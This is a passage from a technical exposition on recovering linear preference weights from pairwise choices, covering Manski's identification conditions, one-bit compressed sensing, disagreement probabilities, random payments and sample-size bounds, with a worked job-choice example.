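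For any difference in the other features, some amount of pay compensates for it exactly, and the data include slightly larger and slightly smaller amounts. *Distributed Estimation and Inference for Semi-parametric Binary Response Models* (2022) describes the continuous feature as a random threshold that the rest of the weighted sum has to exceed. Researchers use this model in dose-response studies, among others.

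Most problems don't need pay differences that cover the whole line. If jobs differ by zero or one point on free time and commute, pay differences only need to vary continuously around −0.545 when only free time is better and around −0.273 when only commute is better. The analyst has to cover a wider range only because these thresholds are unknown.

However, the pay differences must include the thresholds. Manski's *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response. Asymptotic properties of the maximum score estimator* (1985) also shows that the weights are not identified if the features are bounded and the weighted sum stays away from zero. Suppose pay always differs by one to three points, while free time and commute each differ by at most one. The better-paid job then wins every comparison by at least 0.10. The answers show only that pay counts at least as much as the other two features together.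 A quarter of the triangle remains, even though pay is continuous and the differences have full rank.

### Errors with a median of zero

Manski's conditions do not require error-free answers. They allow an error in each utility difference, provided that its median is zero for every difference vector. *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) expresses this in terms of κ(x), the probability of choosing the option that x favours. A zero median implies that w*·x ≥ 0 exactly when κ(x) ≥ 1/2, or

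w*·x (κ(x) − 1/2) ≥ 0.

If the analyst has enough data to learn which option a person chooses more than half the time, the analyst can treat that majority choice as an error-free answer. A 51% majority works as well as a 99% majority, and error rates can differ between pairs. The cone condition then applies to majority choices in the same way as it does to error-free answers.

The same work proves a near-converse. If choice probabilities of exactly 0, 1/2 and 1 have no chance of occurring, then any probabilities that satisfy the inequality are consistent with some error whose median is zero. Under the zero-median assumption, the analyst can therefore learn only the signs of utility differences from the choice frequencies, which is why full rank alone is still not enough. With a known link function, the analyst could also convert each frequency into the size of a utility difference.

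*Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* notes that the median also has to be unique. Suppose the error is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every number between −1 and 1, including zero, is then a median of the error. Any pair with a utility difference smaller than 1 would produce a 50–50 split, so the near ties that identification relies on would not show which option is better.

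Even when Manski's conditions hold, a sample contains finitely many pairs. Rosen and Ura define the *finite sample identified set* as the weight vectors an analyst could not rule out even with perfect knowledge of the choice probabilities for the pairs in the sample. If there are no ties, this set is the cell between the pairs' boundaries that contains w*. For n pairs and d features, they quote an upper bound on the number of cells,

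2 [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Ten pairs of jobs with three features make at most 92 cells. Ten yes-or-no answers could form 1,024 patterns, so most patterns are impossible for a person with fixed weights and no errors.

### Local strictness

*Recovering Preferences From Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) studies a more general version of the problem, in which a person's preference over options need not come from a weighted sum or even be transitive. Its main condition is *local strictness*. A preference is locally strict if, whenever a is at least as good as b, there are options a′ and b′ as close as we like to a and b such that a′ is strictly better than b′.

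Local strictness rules out thick regions of indifference. If pay can take any value and has a positive weight, a slight raise breaks any tie, so the preference is locally strict. If every feature takes only whole-number values, the condition always fails, because each job ties with itself and no other job is close enough to break that tie.

The convergence theorem also requires a questionnaire that Chambers and colleagues call "exhaustive". Its options must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the person must eventually compare every pair of them. Suppose that after each answer, the analyst picks any preference from the permitted class that fits all the answers so far. If the class contains the true preference and the set of options meets a mild technical requirement, the picks converge to the true preference however the analyst chooses among the candidates. This happens because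 two different locally strict preferences must disagree about some pair in the questionnaire, so some answer eventually rules out each false candidate.

The permitted class must also be *closed*, meaning that a sequence of preferences in the class cannot converge to one outside it. Chambers and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. In it, someone prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and the questionnaire never includes 0. Under a rival preference, 0 and 1 are tied for best, and the numbers get worse from 0 to 1/k and better from 1/k to 1. For any finite set of questions, a large enough k puts 1/k below the smallest number asked about, so the rival fits every answer. As k grows, the rivals converge to a preference in which 0 is at least as good as every other number, which is wrong and not locally strict. If the analyst allows every locally strict preference, some sequence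 of preferences fits all the answers and still converges to indifference among all options.

Restricting the class to linear utilities solves this problem. Chambers and colleagues verify the conditions for expected utility, where the options are lotteries, the features are the probabilities of the prizes, and the weights are the values of the prizes. They exclude a person who is indifferent between all lotteries. They also point out that the questionnaire can use lotteries from any convex, compact region with an interior. The cone condition explains why a small region is enough, since the analyst can form a difference in any direction inside it, including directions close to every exact trade-off, on both sides of it.

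The exhaustive design goes far beyond what linear utilities require, since Manski's conditions can hold even when free time and commute each take only two values. But an analyst can use the exhaustive design without assuming that the preference is linear. A second theorem allows for mistakes if the person chooses the better option more than half the time, the analyst draws options at random from the whole range, and ties have probability zero.

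### Features that differ by one

The simplest failure occurs when every pair differs by +1 or −1 on each of two features. The second feature counts as good under the weight vector (1, 1/2) and bad under (1, −1/2), but both vectors give the same answer to every comparison.

| Difference vector | Utility difference under (1, 1/2) | Utility difference under (1, −1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
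| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| (−1, −1) | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The first feature determines every answer. Because the person accepts both (1, 1) and (1, −1), the analyst learns that the first weight is at least as large as both the second weight and its negative. These inequalities allow any direction from 45° below the first axis to 45° above it. A quarter of the circle therefore remains possible even with unlimited error-free data, although the difference vectors have full rank.

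In *One-Bit Compressed Sensing With Non-Gaussian Measurements*, Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues (2012) give this example for one-bit compressed sensing, a signal-processing problem with the same mathematics, in which an engineer reconstructs a signal from only the signs of random measurements. Plan and Vershynin (2011) had made the same point with (1, 0) and (1, 1/2) in *One-Bit Compressed Sensing by Linear Programming*. They contrast this case with measurements whose distribution is the same in every direction, for which recovery works. Such measurements include near ties for any signal.

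The problem is worst when one weight dominates. Ai and colleagues prove that ±1 measurements recover a signal approximately if its largest entry is small compared with its length. When many weights are similar in size, the utility difference is a sum of many randomly signed terms and is close to normally distributed, so small differences of both signs are common. The recovery is only approximate because their bound on the squared error includes a term that does not shrink with more data and is proportional to the square root of the largest entry. For d equal weights and a signal of length one, this term is a constant times d^(−1/4), where d^(−1/4) is 0.5 for 16 features and 0.1 for 10,000. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a questionnaire about a few job features.

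### Features that differ by whole numbers

A wider range of differences narrows the possible weight ratios, but a finite list of comparisons still leaves a range of them. Suppose both features can differ by any whole number from −K to K, and the true ratio w₂/w₁ is 0.31. A trade that gains p points of the first feature and loses q points of the second is worth accepting exactly when w₂/w₁ is at most p/q. Each comparison therefore shows whether the ratio is above a fraction whose numerator and denominator are at most K. Rosen and Ura describe the same structure for any two features, with cut points at the ratios of the observed feature values.

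With unlimited error-free answers, the analyst can find the two neighbouring fractions on either side of the true ratio, but cannot tell where the ratio lies between them.

| Largest difference K | What unlimited data reveal about w₂/w₁ | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 5 | between 1/4 and 1/3 | 0.083 |
| 10 | between 3/10 and 1/3 | 0.033 |
| 20 | between 4/13 and 5/16 | 0.0048 |
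| 50 | between 13/42 and 9/29 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | exactly 31/100, if the person can report a tie | 0 |

At K = 10, people with ratios of 0.301 and 0.333 would answer every question alike. At K = 100, the trade (31, −100) is an exact tie, which fixes the ratio at 0.31. If the questionnaire forces a choice, the answers still leave a range of possible ratios on one side of 0.31.

The analyst's result also depends on the person's ratio. Someone with a ratio of exactly 1/3 would report a tie on (1, −3), so K = 3 would be enough to find the ratio exactly. Someone with an irrational ratio, such as 1/√10, would not report a tie on these pairs at any K. The interval would still shrink towards the true ratio as K increased, because the fractions would come arbitrarily close to it from both sides.

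### Pairs with an obvious winner

If the weights are already known to be non-negative, dominated pairs add no information about them, even when features vary continuously. Ge and colleagues use this to prove an impossibility theorem for an analyst who receives random pairs and cannot choose them.

The proof uses two possible people, one who cares only about pay and one who cares only about free time. Their weight vectors are √2 apart. Both people give the same answers, so any estimation method produces the same distribution of estimates for both. No estimate can be closer than √2/2 to both vectors. Therefore, however many answers the method uses, its squared error must be at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2 for at least one of the two people.

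The cone generated by the answers and the non-negativity constraints is just the set of vectors with no negative entries, which is much smaller than a half-space. An analyst who had not assumed that the weights are non-negative might at least learn this from the answers.

The theorem shows that some distributions of random pairs make the weights impossible to learn. Random pairs that meet Manski's conditions do identify the weights. The theorem also assumes that the noise model is unknown. An analyst who knows the link function can learn about the weights from how often mistakes occur on dominated pairs.

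### The set that discrete features leave

Many features are discrete, such as education levels, income brackets and yes-or-no attributes. Econometricians who work with them often describe the identified set rather than a single answer. This set contains every weight vector consistent with unlimited data. Komarova (2013), in *Binary choice models with discrete regressors*, derives sharp bounds on each weight when all features are discrete and errors have a median of zero. A sharp bound is one that no method could tighten with the same data and assumptions. Her recursive formulas also help analyse what happens as the values of one feature become more closely spaced, which corresponds to increasing K in the whole-number example.

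Separate bounds on each weight do not fully describe the set of weight vectors that fit the answers. Each weight in the vector (0.75, 0, 0.25) is within the range that the three job answers allow, but the vector contradicts the answer that free time counts at least as much as commute.

Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov's *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2024 version) describes the full identified set and shows how ties determine its dimension. With d features and a fixed scale, the dimension is d − 1 − r, where r is the number of independent ties. The set therefore has full dimension when there are no ties and shrinks to a single point when there are d − 1 independent ties. Under their assumptions, a tie appears in the data as a choice probability of exactly 1/2.

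In a job version of one of their designs, each question compares a job at home with a job in another city that offers either the same pay or one more point. The weight on pay is fixed at 1, and α is the utility of moving. From the choices, the analyst learns whether α is above, below or equal to 0, and whether it is above, below or equal to −1. If α = −0.9, the analyst learns only that it is between −1 and 0. If α = −1, the extra pay exactly compensates for moving, so people split evenly between the two jobs and the analyst learns α exactly. A tiny change in the person's weights can therefore determine whether the analyst learns the exact value of α or only a range.

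This jump makes estimation difficult because, when the true choice probability is 1/2, the majority in a sample is about equally likely to fall on either side, however large the sample. The latest version (June 2026) of *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov, 2022) proves that standard estimators which rely on majorities can then fail to converge. With α = −1, about half of all samples would put α below −1 and the other half between −1 and 0. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov instead keep the values that belong to the estimated set, including its edges, in more than half of all samples, and they approximate that share by resampling the data. Only −1 qualifies here, so the method recovers the right answer.

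How much this matters depends on how common exact ties are. If the features take finitely many values, almost every weight vector produces no ties, and the 2024 version acknowledges that the standard majority-based estimator then finds the correct set. Khan and colleagues reply that ties correspond to meaningful situations, such as voters who are indifferent between candidates and would be the first to respond to a policy. They apply their method to the 2019 general election in the United Kingdom to examine whether a constituency's vote to leave the European Union made the Labour Party less likely to keep the seat. Their estimated set is smaller than the standard one and has a lower dimension. It also supports a conclusion about the effect of the Leave vote in Labour-held seats that the standard estimate does not.

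*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) starts from the choice probabilities instead. These probabilities determine the identified set, so an analyst can use Bayesian methods to find which probabilities are plausible given the data, then calculate the identified set for each plausible value. More data make these sets more alike, but do not shrink the set implied by the true probabilities.

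## How the features of the compared options set the size of the feasible set

Even when unlimited comparisons would identify the weights, a wrong weight vector can remain consistent with thousands of answers if the comparisons that would rule it out are rare. How rare they are depends on the features of the options. Suppose an analyst draws pairs at random from a fixed distribution and gets error-free answers. In this section, x is the first option's features minus the second's, regardless of which option the person prefers.

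The plane at right angles to w* divides the difference vectors the person would accept from those they would refuse. A wrong weight vector w has its own dividing plane, and a comparison rules out w only if the difference vector x falls in the wedge between the two planes, where w*·x and w·x have opposite signs. The disagreement probability of w and w* is the chance that a random pair's difference vector falls in this wedge. If it is 25%, w has a 6% chance of remaining feasible after ten comparisons, but if it is 1%, that chance is 90%. The feasible set therefore tends to extend furthest in directions with a low disagreement probability.

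The disagreement probability is also the error rate of an analyst who uses w to predict the person's answers, so the wrong weight vectors that stay in the feasible set longest are the ones that predict those answers best.

### The angle between two weight vectors

The disagreement probability is simplest when x is equally likely to point in any direction. Only the part of x that lies in the flat plane containing w and w* affects the signs of w·x and w*·x, and that part is also equally likely to point in any direction. The two dividing planes cut this flat plane along two lines, which meet at the same angle θ as w and w*. The answers differ in two opposite sectors between the lines. Each sector covers θ out of a full circle of 2π, so

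disagreement probability = 2θ/2π = θ/π.

*Dimension Reduction by Random Hyperplane Tessellations* (Plan and Vershynin, 2013) uses this fact to measure the distance between two directions by counting the random planes that separate them. The formula does not depend on the number of features or the length of x. In the job example, the weights (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), which were still feasible after three answers, are at an angle of 26.5° to w*, so the answers to about 15% of such random pairs would rule them out.

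*Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions* (2018) covers decision rules with a threshold, which could describe someone who leaves a job only for one that is better by a fixed amount. If two people have the same threshold and weight vectors of length one, separated by an angle θ, they disagree with probability at most θ/π.

### Unequal spreads and correlated features

Real features rarely vary equally in all directions. Suppose x is Gaussian with mean zero, which holds automatically if the order of the options is random, and has covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each feature difference, and the other entries show how the differences vary together. Such an x has the same distribution as Σ^(1/2)g, where g has independent standard normal entries and Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. Then

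w·x = w·(Σ^(1/2)g) = (Σ^(1/2)w)·g.

Since g is equally likely to point in any direction, the earlier formula applies to the transformed weights. The disagreement probability is the angle between Σ^(1/2)w and Σ^(1/2)w*, divided by π. The cosine of this angle is

wᵀΣw* / √(wᵀΣw · w*ᵀΣw*),

which is the correlation between the utility differences under the two weight vectors.

A person who cares equally about pay and free time has weights w* = (1, 1). The table shows how often a random pair of jobs rules out the weights (1, 0), which ignore free time, and (1, 0.8), which undervalue it slightly. A pair has a trade-off if one job is better on pay and the other on free time.

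| Differences in pay and free time | Pairs with a trade-off | Pairs that rule out (1, 0) | Pairs that rule out (1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal spreads, uncorrelated | 50% | 25% | 3.5% |
| free time varies a tenth as much as pay | 50% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| equal spreads, correlation +0.9 | 14.4% | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| equal spreads, correlation −0.9 | 85.6% | 42.8% | 14.4% |

Only pairs with a trade-off can shrink the feasible set here, because when one job is better on both features, all three weight vectors give the same answer. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) give different answers only when the lower-paid job offers enough extra free time to outweigh the difference in pay. When pay and free time vary equally, this happens in exactly half of the trade-offs, whatever the correlation. When free time varies only a tenth as much as pay, trade-offs are still common, but free time outweighs pay in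 only about 6% of them.

The negative correlation helps because the person likes both features. If the person disliked one of them, a positive correlation would produce the trade-offs instead.

The same calculation works for any number of features. If w disagrees with w* on fewer than half of the pairs, the analyst can rescale w so that w = w* + v, where v·x is uncorrelated with w*·x. The angle in the formula then has the tangent

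(standard deviation of v·x) / (standard deviation of w*·x).

For the weights (1, 0), rescaling gives (2, 0) = (1, 1) + (1, −1), so v = (1, −1). At a correlation of −0.9, the standard deviation is 1.95 for v·x and 0.45 for w*·x. At +0.9, the two values swap. The most informative pairs are therefore those whose options differ a lot in their individual features but little in overall value.

Changing a feature's units does not make it easier to learn. If the analyst measures free time in hours instead of days, its scores grow and its weight shrinks by the same factor, so w·x stays the same for every pair and the disagreement probability does not change. A feature is easy to learn only if its variation matters enough to the person relative to the variation in the other features.

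One navigation task in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* has a reward function with a weight of −8 for stepping on lava and three other weights between −2 and −0.05. Yet two randomly sampled trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch, so many comparisons are uninformative. With random sampling, emergency stops led to better-performing reward functions than comparisons did. An emergency stop is also a comparison, between halting and continuing, but most stops occurred just before the agent entered lava.

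A small grid with two features gave the opposite result. The feasible set from random comparisons kept shrinking as the number of answers rose from 1 to 20, until it was a thin sliver. The set from emergency stops stayed wide because a halted run and its continuation share a path, and repeated stops cut the set in similar directions. The difference vectors explain both results better than the type of feedback does.

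### Why clear-cut pairs leave the weights uncertain

When w is close to w*, the wedge between their dividing planes is thin, and most of the pairs in it are close to ties. Suppose the feature differences are independent standard normal variables, w* has length one, and w is 5° away. About 98% of the pairs that rule out w have a utility difference smaller than 0.175 under w*, compared with about 14% of all pairs. An analyst who discards pairs this close as too difficult therefore loses almost all the evidence against w.

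If the distribution never produces close pairs, some wrong weight vectors remain feasible however many pairs the analyst draws. Suppose w* has length one and every difference vector x has length at most one, and let the margin γ be the smallest absolute utility difference the distribution can produce. As with the finite questionnaires discussed earlier, every w within distance γ of w* agrees with every answer, because w·x and w*·x differ by at most γ. An analyst who writes the questions can reduce the margin by asking about closer pairs, but drawing more pairs from this distribution cannot. The feasible set therefore always includes every direction within about 5.7° of w* if γ = 0.1, and within 30° if γ = 0.5.

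A small margin has little effect on the chance of ruling out distant vectors. Suppose there are two features, x has length one and a random direction, and the analyst discards pairs with a utility difference below 0.1. The chance that a remaining pair rules out a vector 45° from w* then falls from 25% to 23%. It falls from 5.6% to 2.5% for a vector 10° away, and from 2.8% to zero for one 5° away.

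The gap that prevents the analyst from recovering the weights also makes prediction easy, since any vector within γ of w* predicts every answer correctly. An analyst who tests a fitted weight vector on more pairs from the same distribution could find no errors and still have the wrong weights. The error would appear only when someone used the weights to choose between options closer in value than those pairs.

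### Density conditions

Ge and colleagues prove that an analyst with error-free answers can learn to predict further answers well under any distribution of pairs. Their dominated pairs show that the analyst may still be unable to learn the weights. Learning the weights also requires that any two weight vectors with a low disagreement probability be close in angle. Researchers usually ensure this with conditions on the density of x, which describes how concentrated the difference vectors are around each point.

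One such condition is that the distribution be *well-behaved*. Ge and colleagues use a definition with four parameters, k, L, R and U. For every projection of the distribution onto k dimensions, the density must be at least L within distance R of the origin and at most U everywhere. Suppose this holds for x with k = 2. Within distance R, the two sectors where w and w* disagree have a combined area of R²θ, so

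disagreement probability ≥ LR²θ.

For a standard Gaussian with R = 1, L is about 0.097, so the bound is about 0.097θ. The true value is θ/π, or about 0.318θ.

The lower limit L ensures that some difference vectors fall in every wedge, and the upper limit U prevents too many from falling in a thin one. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) points out that a small angle doesn't guarantee a low disagreement probability when the distribution is unknown. In the table of pay and free time, (1, 0.8) is only 6.3° from (1, 1), but at a correlation of −0.9 it gives the wrong answer for 14.4% of pairs. These errors make (1, 0.8) worse for predicting answers but easier to rule out.

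Another condition is *log-concavity*, meaning that the logarithm of the density is concave. The density then has a single peak or plateau and no gaps. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) lists the Gaussian, the logistic and the uniform distribution over any convex set as examples. It also requires the distribution to be *isotropic*, with mean zero and identity covariance matrix. Under these conditions, the disagreement probability is at least cθ, where the constant c is the same for every such distribution and any number of features.

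The proof projects x onto the plane containing w and w*. The projection is also isotropic and log-concave, so its density near the centre cannot be too low. *Efficient active learning of sparse halfspaces with arbitrary bounded noise* (2020) gives a density of at least 2⁻¹⁶ within distance 1/9 of the origin. The formula LR²θ then gives a disagreement probability of at least θ divided by about 5.3 million. This constant is too small to use in planning a questionnaire because it has to cover the worst distribution in the class. However, the result shows that adding features cannot drive the ratio of disagreement probability to angle towards zero.

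The isotropy requirement can be relaxed if the covariance matrix Σ of x has full rank. Multiplying x by Σ^(-1/2) makes its covariance the identity, and the bound then applies to the angle between Σ^(1/2)w and Σ^(1/2)w*. The Gaussian formula therefore gives the right order of magnitude for any log-concave distribution with mean zero. If the analyst draws both options independently from the same log-concave distribution, their difference is log-concave and has mean zero.

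Balcan and Long also prove that under an isotropic log-concave distribution, most of the disagreement between two close vectors lies near the dividing plane, as in the Gaussian example. A margin removes the pairs near that plane. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms relied on the link between angle and disagreement, and that under a margin condition the density is no longer even across directions.

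The earlier examples of failure all violate these density conditions. If pay always differs by one to three points and the order of the jobs is random, the distribution of pay differences has a gap between −1 and 1. If one option in every pair dominates the other, the density is zero wherever one feature is traded off against another. Features that take only whole-number values have no density, because all the probability is on separate points.

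### Many features with similar weights

Density conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a good estimate. For example, Ai and colleagues showed that ±1 features allow an approximately right estimate if no single weight dominates. In the simplest version of their method, the analyst points every difference vector towards the preferred option, averages the vectors, and rescales the result to length one.

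With independent standard normal features and a w* of length one, this average converges to √(2/π) w*. The parts of the differences at right angles to w* cancel out because they are as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the answer. With ±1 features they may not cancel. Suppose jobs differ by +1 or −1 on pay, free time and commute, and the true weights are (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). Pay decides every answer because 0.55 is more than 0.30 + 0.15. The average therefore converges to (1, 0, 0), which is 31° from the true direction.

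If there are five such features with weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2 : 1 : 1, no single feature decides every answer. Counting all 32 difference vectors shows that the average converges to the ratio 5 : 3 : 3 : 1 : 1. The method exaggerates the largest weight, but its estimate is only 7.4° from the true direction.

Ai and colleagues prove a general bound for features whose differences are independent and have the same symmetric distribution with variance one. The distribution also has to be *sub-gaussian*, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution. This includes ±1 and every other bounded distribution. If w* has length one, M is its largest entry in absolute value and ŵ is the estimate from n error-free answers, then with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−β²),

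|ŵ − w*|² ≤ C(κ³√M + κ(W + β)/√n).

Here κ measures how heavy the tails are, W measures the size of the set of weight vectors the analyst allows, and C is an unspecified constant. More answers shrink the term with √n but not the term with √M. Ai and colleagues also show that the condition on M is unnecessary if each feature's distribution is close enough to normal, although a smaller fixed error remains.

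Dirksen and Mendelson (2018), in *Non-Gaussian Hyperplane Tessellations and Robust One-Bit Compressed Sensing*, restate the condition in terms of a target error ρ, requiring M to be at most about ρ⁴. Ignoring constants, equal weights would need 256 features to meet this condition for an error of 0.5, and 100 million for an error of 0.1. The condition is very pessimistic for some weight vectors, since the error in the five-feature example is only 0.13.

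However, the bound assumes independent features, so it does not cover the correlated differences in the table. It also concerns the accuracy of one estimate, not the size of the feasible set. With five ±1 features, even unlimited answers leave a range of feasible directions, and the analyst cannot tell from the answers how far the estimate is from w*.

### Adding a random amount of money

An analyst who can attach a payment to one of the options does not need many features or similar weights. Suppose the analyst adds a random amount of money τ to the first option. If τ is negative, the money goes to the second option. If all weights are in units of money, the weight on money is 1 and the person prefers the first option when w*·x + τ > 0.

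For a given x, the answers under w and w* differ exactly when −τ falls between w·x and w*·x. If τ is uniformly distributed between −λ and λ, and both utility differences are within that range, the probability of this is

|(w − w*)·x| / 2λ.

This is a step in a proof by Dirksen and Mendelson, who study the signal-processing version of the method, called *dithering*. Engineers add noise to a measurement before reducing it to a single bit.

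Without payments, comparisons with two ±1 features can never distinguish a person with weights (1, 1/2) from a person with weights (1, −1/2). If the unit is $1,000, one would pay $500 for a point of the second feature and the other would pay $500 to avoid it. The weight vectors differ by (0, 1), so |(w − w*)·x| is always 1. With payments of up to $1,500 in either direction, a third of comparisons distinguish the two people.

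The range of payments affects how many comparisons distinguish the two people. If the analyst limits payments to $500, none is large enough to change either person's choice. With a limit of $1,000, a quarter of the comparisons distinguish them. With a limit of $15,000, the payment decides most comparisons, and only one in thirty distinguishes them. The analyst therefore needs a rough idea of how much the features are worth before drawing the payments.

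The payment acts as one more feature, with difference τ and weight 1. It is the continuous feature that Manski's conditions require, but the analyst creates it rather than having to find it in the data. Payments also let the analyst learn the length of w in units of money. *A resolution of the Gaussian hyperplane tessellation conjecture on the sphere* (2025) explains that planes through the origin can distinguish vectors only by direction, and that shifting the planes randomly extends the method to vectors of any length. The overall scale of utility remains unknown, because setting the weight on money to 1 is a convention.

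Dirksen and Mendelson prove that this works for a wide range of feature distributions. Suppose the differences are symmetric with the identity matrix as their covariance, no allowed weight vector is longer than R, and λ is a suitable multiple of R. If the features are sub-gaussian and there are enough comparisons, then with high probability every two allowed vectors that are at least ρ apart disagree on a share of the comparisons that is at least a constant times

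|w − w′| / R.

This bound holds for all such pairs of vectors at once, with no condition on the largest weight. Any vector that agrees with every answer must therefore be within ρ of w*, which limits the size of the feasible set.

A similar lower bound holds for features with much heavier tails, as long as the root-mean-square of any weighted sum of the feature differences is at most a fixed multiple of its average absolute value. This condition prevents (w − w*)·x from being tiny in almost every comparison. Heavier tails weaken the matching upper bound, but the analyst can rule out wrong vectors without it. *Optimal Quantized Compressed Sensing via Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) analyses a practical algorithm for estimating the weights from sub-gaussian features and uniform shifts. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts an estimate to fit the answers better and then moves it back into the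 set of allowed vectors.

Random payments can also make dominated pairs informative. In the job example, dividing the weights by the weight on pay gives about (1, 0.545, 0.273). At equal pay, the person prefers a job with one more point of free time and one more point of commute. If the analyst raises the other job's pay by a random amount, the person switches when the raise exceeds about 0.818 points. The analyst can then infer the combined value of the two features from the person's answers.

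If the options always differ by the same amount in free time as in commute, payments reveal only the sum of the two weights, because (w − w*)·x is zero for any w that moves weight from one to the other. The rank condition is therefore still needed with payments. Low variation also remains a problem, since the probability of distinguishing two weight vectors is proportional to |(w − w*)·x|. If free time varies a tenth as much, an error in its weight is a tenth as likely to show up for the same range of payments.

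The method also assumes that each extra unit of money has the same value across the whole range from −λ to λ. If a person values the first $1,000 more than the tenth $1,000, the analyst has to replace the payment with a suitable function of it, such as the logarithm of total pay. Otherwise, the error will distort the fitted weights.

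## How fast random comparisons narrow the set

When random pairs include near ties in every direction, the feasible set shrinks towards w*. The speed is easiest to calculate when the answers contain no errors, the pairs are independent, and the difference vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. The angle between w* and the furthest feasible direction is then of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of features and n is the number of answers. Halving this angle therefore takes about twice as many answers.

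### Two features

With two features, each direction is a point on a circle. Each comparison splits the circle in half with a line through the centre, and the answer rules out one half. After n answers, the feasible set is the arc around w* between the nearest line on each side.

To find its expected width, start at w* and turn in one direction until you meet a line. Each line crosses this half of the circle exactly once, at a uniformly random point, so the chance of meeting no line within an angle t is (1 − t/π)ⁿ. Integrating this from t = 0 to π gives an average distance of π/(n + 1). The other side has the same average, so

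expected width of the feasible arc = 2π/(n + 1).

The arc's average width is 180° after one answer, 36° after 9 and 3.6° after 99. An analyst who picks the middle of the arc will be off by a quarter of that width on average, or 9° after 9 answers and 0.9° after 99.

Nine lines cut the circle into 18 arcs with an average width of 20°. The arc containing w* is wider on average because a wide arc is more likely to contain w*. A new line narrows this arc only if it crosses the arc, so progress slows as the arc shrinks. Once the arc is 3.6° wide, only 2% of random lines cross it, and the analyst could have predicted the answers to the other 98% of comparisons.

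With real features, comparisons can narrow the set much less than this formula predicts. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* generated 200 grid layouts and compared every optimal action with every non-optimal one. The resulting constraints left a thin wedge of reward functions in some layouts and a much larger region in others, typically because those layouts had more cells of one type and their optimal trajectories were harder to tell apart by their features.

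### One wrong direction

With any number of features, a random comparison rules out a direction at angle θ from w* with probability θ/π, so that direction remains feasible after n answers with probability (1 − θ/π)ⁿ. After 100 answers, that probability is 0.3% for a direction 10° from w* and 57% for one 1° away. Along any path chosen in advance, the average distance from w* to the edge of the feasible set is still π/(n + 1).

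Random comparisons do not shrink the feasible set exponentially, even though the chance that any fixed direction remains feasible falls exponentially. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) concludes that random half-space constraints reduce the ambiguity about a reward function exponentially. Its proof takes a finite list of candidate reward functions and uses the average number of possible constraints that rule out a candidate. With two features, a random comparison rules out half of all directions on average, so by this reasoning 0.2% of the circle would remain after nine answers. The true expected share is 10%, because directions close to w* are much less likely to be ruled out than the average direction.

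The calculation also requires independent pairs, and pairs drawn repeatedly from one pool of options are not independent. If two weight vectors both rank job A above B and B above C, they must also agree on A and C, so the third comparison cannot separate them. Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that some earlier guarantees hold only if each option appears in a single pair. For reused options with Gaussian features and noisy answers, they prove that a sufficient number of comparisons grows almost in proportion to the size of the pool.

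### All wrong directions at once

After 53 answers, the analyst has a 95% chance of having ruled out any given direction 10° from w*. The chance that the whole feasible set lies within 10° of w* is lower, because many directions are 10° away and each has its own chance of remaining feasible. The analyst picks an estimate from whichever directions remain.

Suppose first that the person's weight vector is one of 1,000 known candidates, all at least 10° apart. The chance that at least one of the 999 wrong candidates survives n answers is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), which is at most 999 × (17/18)ⁿ. This bound falls below 5% at 174 answers, whatever the number of features.

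If every direction is possible, the analyst can't add up the chances that each wrong direction survives, because there are infinitely many. The analyst can instead cover all directions at least α from w* with finitely many small caps, each containing the directions within some angle δ of its centre. A comparison rules out a whole cap if its plane separates w* from the cap's centre and does not pass through the cap. The plane separates them with probability at least α/π and passes through the cap with probability at most about 0.8δ√d. The second probability grows with d because, in high dimensions, a random plane tends to pass close to any given direction. With δ = α/(6√d), each comparison therefore rules out a given cap with probability at least α/2π.

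At most (3/δ)^d caps are enough to cover the sphere, which is (18√d/α)^d for this δ. By the union bound,

chance that any direction beyond α survives ≤ (18√d/α)^d e^(−nα/2π).

This is at most η when

n ≥ (2π/α) [d log(18√d/α) + log(1/η)].

For a fixed α, the required number of answers therefore grows roughly in proportion to d. Solving for α gives a radius of order d/n times a logarithm. The term with d is the logarithm of the number of caps, and it appears because the answers must rule out every wrong direction instead of one.

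The argument using caps is simple but greatly overestimates how many answers are needed. A tighter estimate uses the corners of the feasible set, because if every corner is within α of w* (for α below 90°), the whole set is too. Each possible corner lies where d − 1 boundaries meet, and it is consistent with the other n − d + 1 answers with probability (1 − θ/π)^(n−d+1), where θ is its angle from w*. Summing these probabilities over all possible corners beyond 10° gives the last column of the table.

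| Features | Answers to rule out one direction 10° away | Answers to bring the whole set within 10°, by caps | The same, by corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 470 | 65 |
| 3 | 53 | 670 | 117 |
| 10 | 53 | 2,190 | 501 |

All these numbers give at least a 95% chance of success. The last two columns are sufficient numbers, so fewer answers may be enough.

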